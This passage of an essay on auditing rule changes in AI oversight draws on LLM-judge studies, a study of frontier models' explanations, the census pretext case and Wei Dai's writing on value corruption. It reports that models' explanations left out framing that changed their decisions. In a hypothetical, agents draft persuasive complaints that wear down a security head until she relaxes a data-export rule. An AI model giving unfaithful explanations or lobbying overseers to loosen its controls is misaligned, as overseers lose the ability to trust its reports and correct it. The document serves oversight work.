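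The researchers then tried an evidence lock. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them, and can't edit the notes afterwards. It then scores the summaries using only the notes, and the scores determine the verdict. With the lock, restoring the original labels changed only 5% to 22% of verdicts. Telling the judges to consider the same four criteria without locking their notes hardly helped, and they still changed 76% to 82% of verdicts. It even made them easier to influence with padding. When the researchers added redundant text to one summary, the score for movement towards that summary was 0.90 to 0.97 with the criteria alone, 0.35 to 0.70 without them and at most 0.18 with the lock.

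The lock succeeded partly because the locked judges called most pairs ties (82% to 94%, even without labels), and a judge that nearly always gives the same answer has little to revise. "Tie" was the right answer for most of these pairs, but the results don't show whether a locked judge would still notice a real difference. The study also reports no confidence intervals, and its judges are far smaller than current frontier models.

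Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested the larger models GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their own decisions, not on judging another system. Each model played a manager about to launch a product, such as a hospital triage assistant, and could inspect safety evidence first, sometimes at a cost. Tafveez then changed one feature of a case at a time and recorded whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation mentioned that feature.

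In one edit, Tafveez replaced a vague offer to look through background materials with a named report that might be in the files. It tested this edit on 25 cases per model, chosen because the framing had already seemed to matter in them. The decision changed in 48% to 80% of the cases, depending on the model, but only 20% to 68% of the explanations mentioned the new framing. The explanation percentages include cases where the decision stayed the same, so they don't show how often the framing changed a decision and went unmentioned.

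The models also mentioned things that had little effect. When Tafveez raised the stated probability of a safety problem, 92% to 97% of Sonnet 4.6's explanations referred to it, but the decision changed in only 30% of cases. A number is easier to mention than a change of wording, and the models had only three to five sentences for their explanations. Still, an auditor who trusted the explanations would have overestimated the role of probability and underestimated the role of framing.

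Before an operator puts a model's explanation in a record, the auditor can test it the same way as a cited rule. For example, the auditor can remove the security review from the case and see whether the overseer still allows the upload. Record writers can also apply the idea of the evidence lock by filling in and fingerprinting the "evidence" field before they decide on the change.

### The census question

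People write misleading reasons too, and the U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows how outsiders can detect them. The U.S. census, taken every ten years, determines how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. In March 2018, Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. He said the Department of Justice had requested the question because it needed better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau, part of Ross's department, had predicted that the question would discourage some noncitizens from responding. Eighteen states and several cities and civic groups sued.

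In June 2018 the government gave the trial court the documents that Ross had supposedly considered. It soon added a memo in which Ross said he had begun considering the question in early 2017, and that his department had asked whether the Department of Justice would request it. The file was clearly incomplete, and the government eventually added more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

The documents showed that Ross had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His director of policy didn't know why Ross wanted it, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Department of Justice to request the question, though neither enforces the Voting Rights Act. When that failed, he had staff look into whether Ross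 could add the question without a request.

Ross's staff also suggested the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which does enforce the act. The division showed interest only after Ross himself had contacted the Attorney General. Its letter of December 2017 drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff and advisers. The division asked specifically for a census question, when a typical request would have been for better data. The Justice Department then declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

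The Court concluded, by five votes to four, that the voting rights explanation "seems to have been contrived". It found that the events as a whole didn't match the only reason Ross had given. It found nothing improper in any single step, since new officials often arrive with plans and ask lawyers to help justify them. A different majority had already found the decision itself reasonable and supported by evidence, so the Court didn't rule out a citizenship question but sent the matter back to the department for a genuine explanation.

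An auditor can look for similar signs in an overseer's log. Work on a rule may have begun before anyone mentioned its supposed purpose, or the team that wanted the change may have written the request it claims to be answering. The people who supposedly needed the change may also have shown no interest in alternatives. The Court held that the trial judge should at first have ordered the government only to complete its own file, but that the contents of the completed file largely justified investigating further. An auditor can likewise ask for the complete record and its drafts first, and interview people or read their messages only if those documents raise doubts.

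### Whether a false reason should matter

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, disagreed with the finding of pretext. He argued that the evidence showed at most that Ross had several reasons and had stated one of them. A senior Justice Department lawyer had drafted the request, and five others had reviewed it. Ross had also changed his plan after hearing from the Census Bureau, which Thomas thought he was unlikely to have done if the process were a sham. Courts normally presume that officials act properly, and Thomas would have given Ross the benefit of the doubt. He warned that opponents of almost any policy could now point to emails and meetings as evidence of a conspiracy.

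This warning applies to audits too. An operator's staff will have mixed motives for most rule changes, and an auditor who treats every unstated motive as a pretext will never finish. It seems reasonable to presume a record is honest if its dates are sound and its rule passes the test on fresh cases. This is compatible with the strict rule's presumption of drift, which applies only to shifts without a valid record.

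Murray (2020), in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law*, goes further than Thomas's doubts about the evidence, arguing that even a proven pretext shouldn't invalidate an otherwise lawful and reasonable decision. He proposes that courts treat pretext as they do in employment discrimination cases, where a false explanation for firing someone strengthens the suspicion of an illegal motive but isn't itself the offence. If an agency had hidden a forbidden motive such as racial bias, a court would strike down the decision because of the bias rather than the pretext.

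Murray argues that an agency can easily satisfy the Court's rule without being honest. The rule applies when the only stated reason is false, so an agency can add a minor reason that it does believe, or leave out the real one. He worries that this encourages more elaborate deception. He also points out that courts often ignore motives in other areas of law. For example, an arrest can be lawful if the known facts justified it, whatever the officer's private reason. And he thinks that requiring reasons is useful even when they are insincere, because officials then have to consider the arguments for and against a decision.

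The majority answered that judicial review would become "an empty ritual" if courts accepted contrived reasons, because courts and the public could not examine the real ones. Murray acknowledges that other scholars have criticised the Court for being too reluctant to look for discriminatory motives. Justice Stephen Breyer and three colleagues agreed with the majority about the pretext but would have rejected the census question anyway. They thought the evidence indicated that asking it would make the citizenship data less accurate, contrary to the decision's stated aim.

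Murray's most useful point for an auditor is that a false reason and a bad decision are separate problems. If the head of security had the authority to allow the uploads and knowingly did so, the change was authorised even if she lied about why, and restoring the block may help nobody. But his argument depends partly on the limits of a court's power over another branch of government, and those limits don't apply to an auditor the operator has hired to examine its records. Reasons also matter more in an overseer's log than in Murray's account, because the operator relies on them when deciding similar cases later, so a false reason will also mislead the people deciding those cases.

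It also matters who was deceived. Suppose the manager with the sales contract told the head of security that developers needed the uploads for testing, and she approved the rule for that reason. She might have refused if she had known about the contract, so her approval is poor evidence that the operator chose this standard. She should decide again, knowing the real reason. If she knew about the contract and left it out of the record, she can correct the record while the rule stays in force. When a stated reason is true but minor and hides a major one, the auditor can ask whether she would have made the change for the stated reason alone.

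### An honest record of a corrupted change

Checking for sincerity can't detect a problem with a rule change when the author believes the reason she records. Suppose the head of security spends the spring reading complaints from teams whose agents can't send customer records to an outside analysis service. The agents drafted many of the complaints, and the arguments are good. By June she believes the old rule was too cautious. Before changing it, she writes a complete record that gives her real reason and cites evidence she had at the time. The new rule shifts the verdict in 36 of 40 covered cases and 3 of 40 near misses.

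The record passes every check, but she may have changed her mind because the complaints wore her down or because the agents found a persuasive but wrong argument. Wei Dai feared this kind of corruption, which the person affected may not notice. An accurate account of her reasoning would document the corrupted judgment without revealing that anything was wrong.

A commenter on one of Dai's posts objected to Dai's description of moral and philosophical reflection as a built-in human safety mechanism. The commenter thought that reflection was dangerous and that instinct was the safeguard. For example, someone might conclude from a grand theory of society that they should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, even though their gut feeling is that killing so many people is wrong.

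Dai replied that the problem of narrow experience applies to instincts too. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient. Few people would trust their intuition about whether they may shut the game down, or whether saving it first makes a difference. Leaving it running is also risky, because running it forever could waste resources that might do more good elsewhere. Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but saw no alternative to learning to do it better. In a later comment, Dai suggested using quick intuition and slow reasoning to check each other.

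Before adopting the rule on customer records, an operator could have several reviewers judge the covered cases without seeing the head of security's argument, then read it and judge the cases again. If most of them are alarmed at first and approve afterwards, the argument changed their judgment. It may have corrected a prejudice or led them to drop a sound objection. Their first reaction deserves some weight because agents sending customer data to outsiders is a familiar danger. It would deserve less for a new kind of action, such as one agent deleting another agent's memory.

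Agreement among the reviewers is weak reassurance if they all work under the same pressure. Dai made a similar point about an AI system that learns values from people. Such a system shouldn't rely on disagreement between people to detect that their values have been corrupted, because they could all have changed in the same direction. At least some reviewers should therefore come from outside the company, or from a team that hasn't been receiving the complaints.

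But people kept away from the pressure can also lack relevant experience. Another participant in the discussion brought up the writer Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique but quickly changed his mind when he underwent it. The head of security may likewise have learned something from the complaints that outsiders don't know, for instance that blocked teams had started emailing the records to one another. Dai answered that people whose judgment we want to protect could still seek out new experiences at a pace they chose. The outside reviewers could do the same by recording their first verdicts and then reading a sample of the original complaints with the agents' arguments removed.
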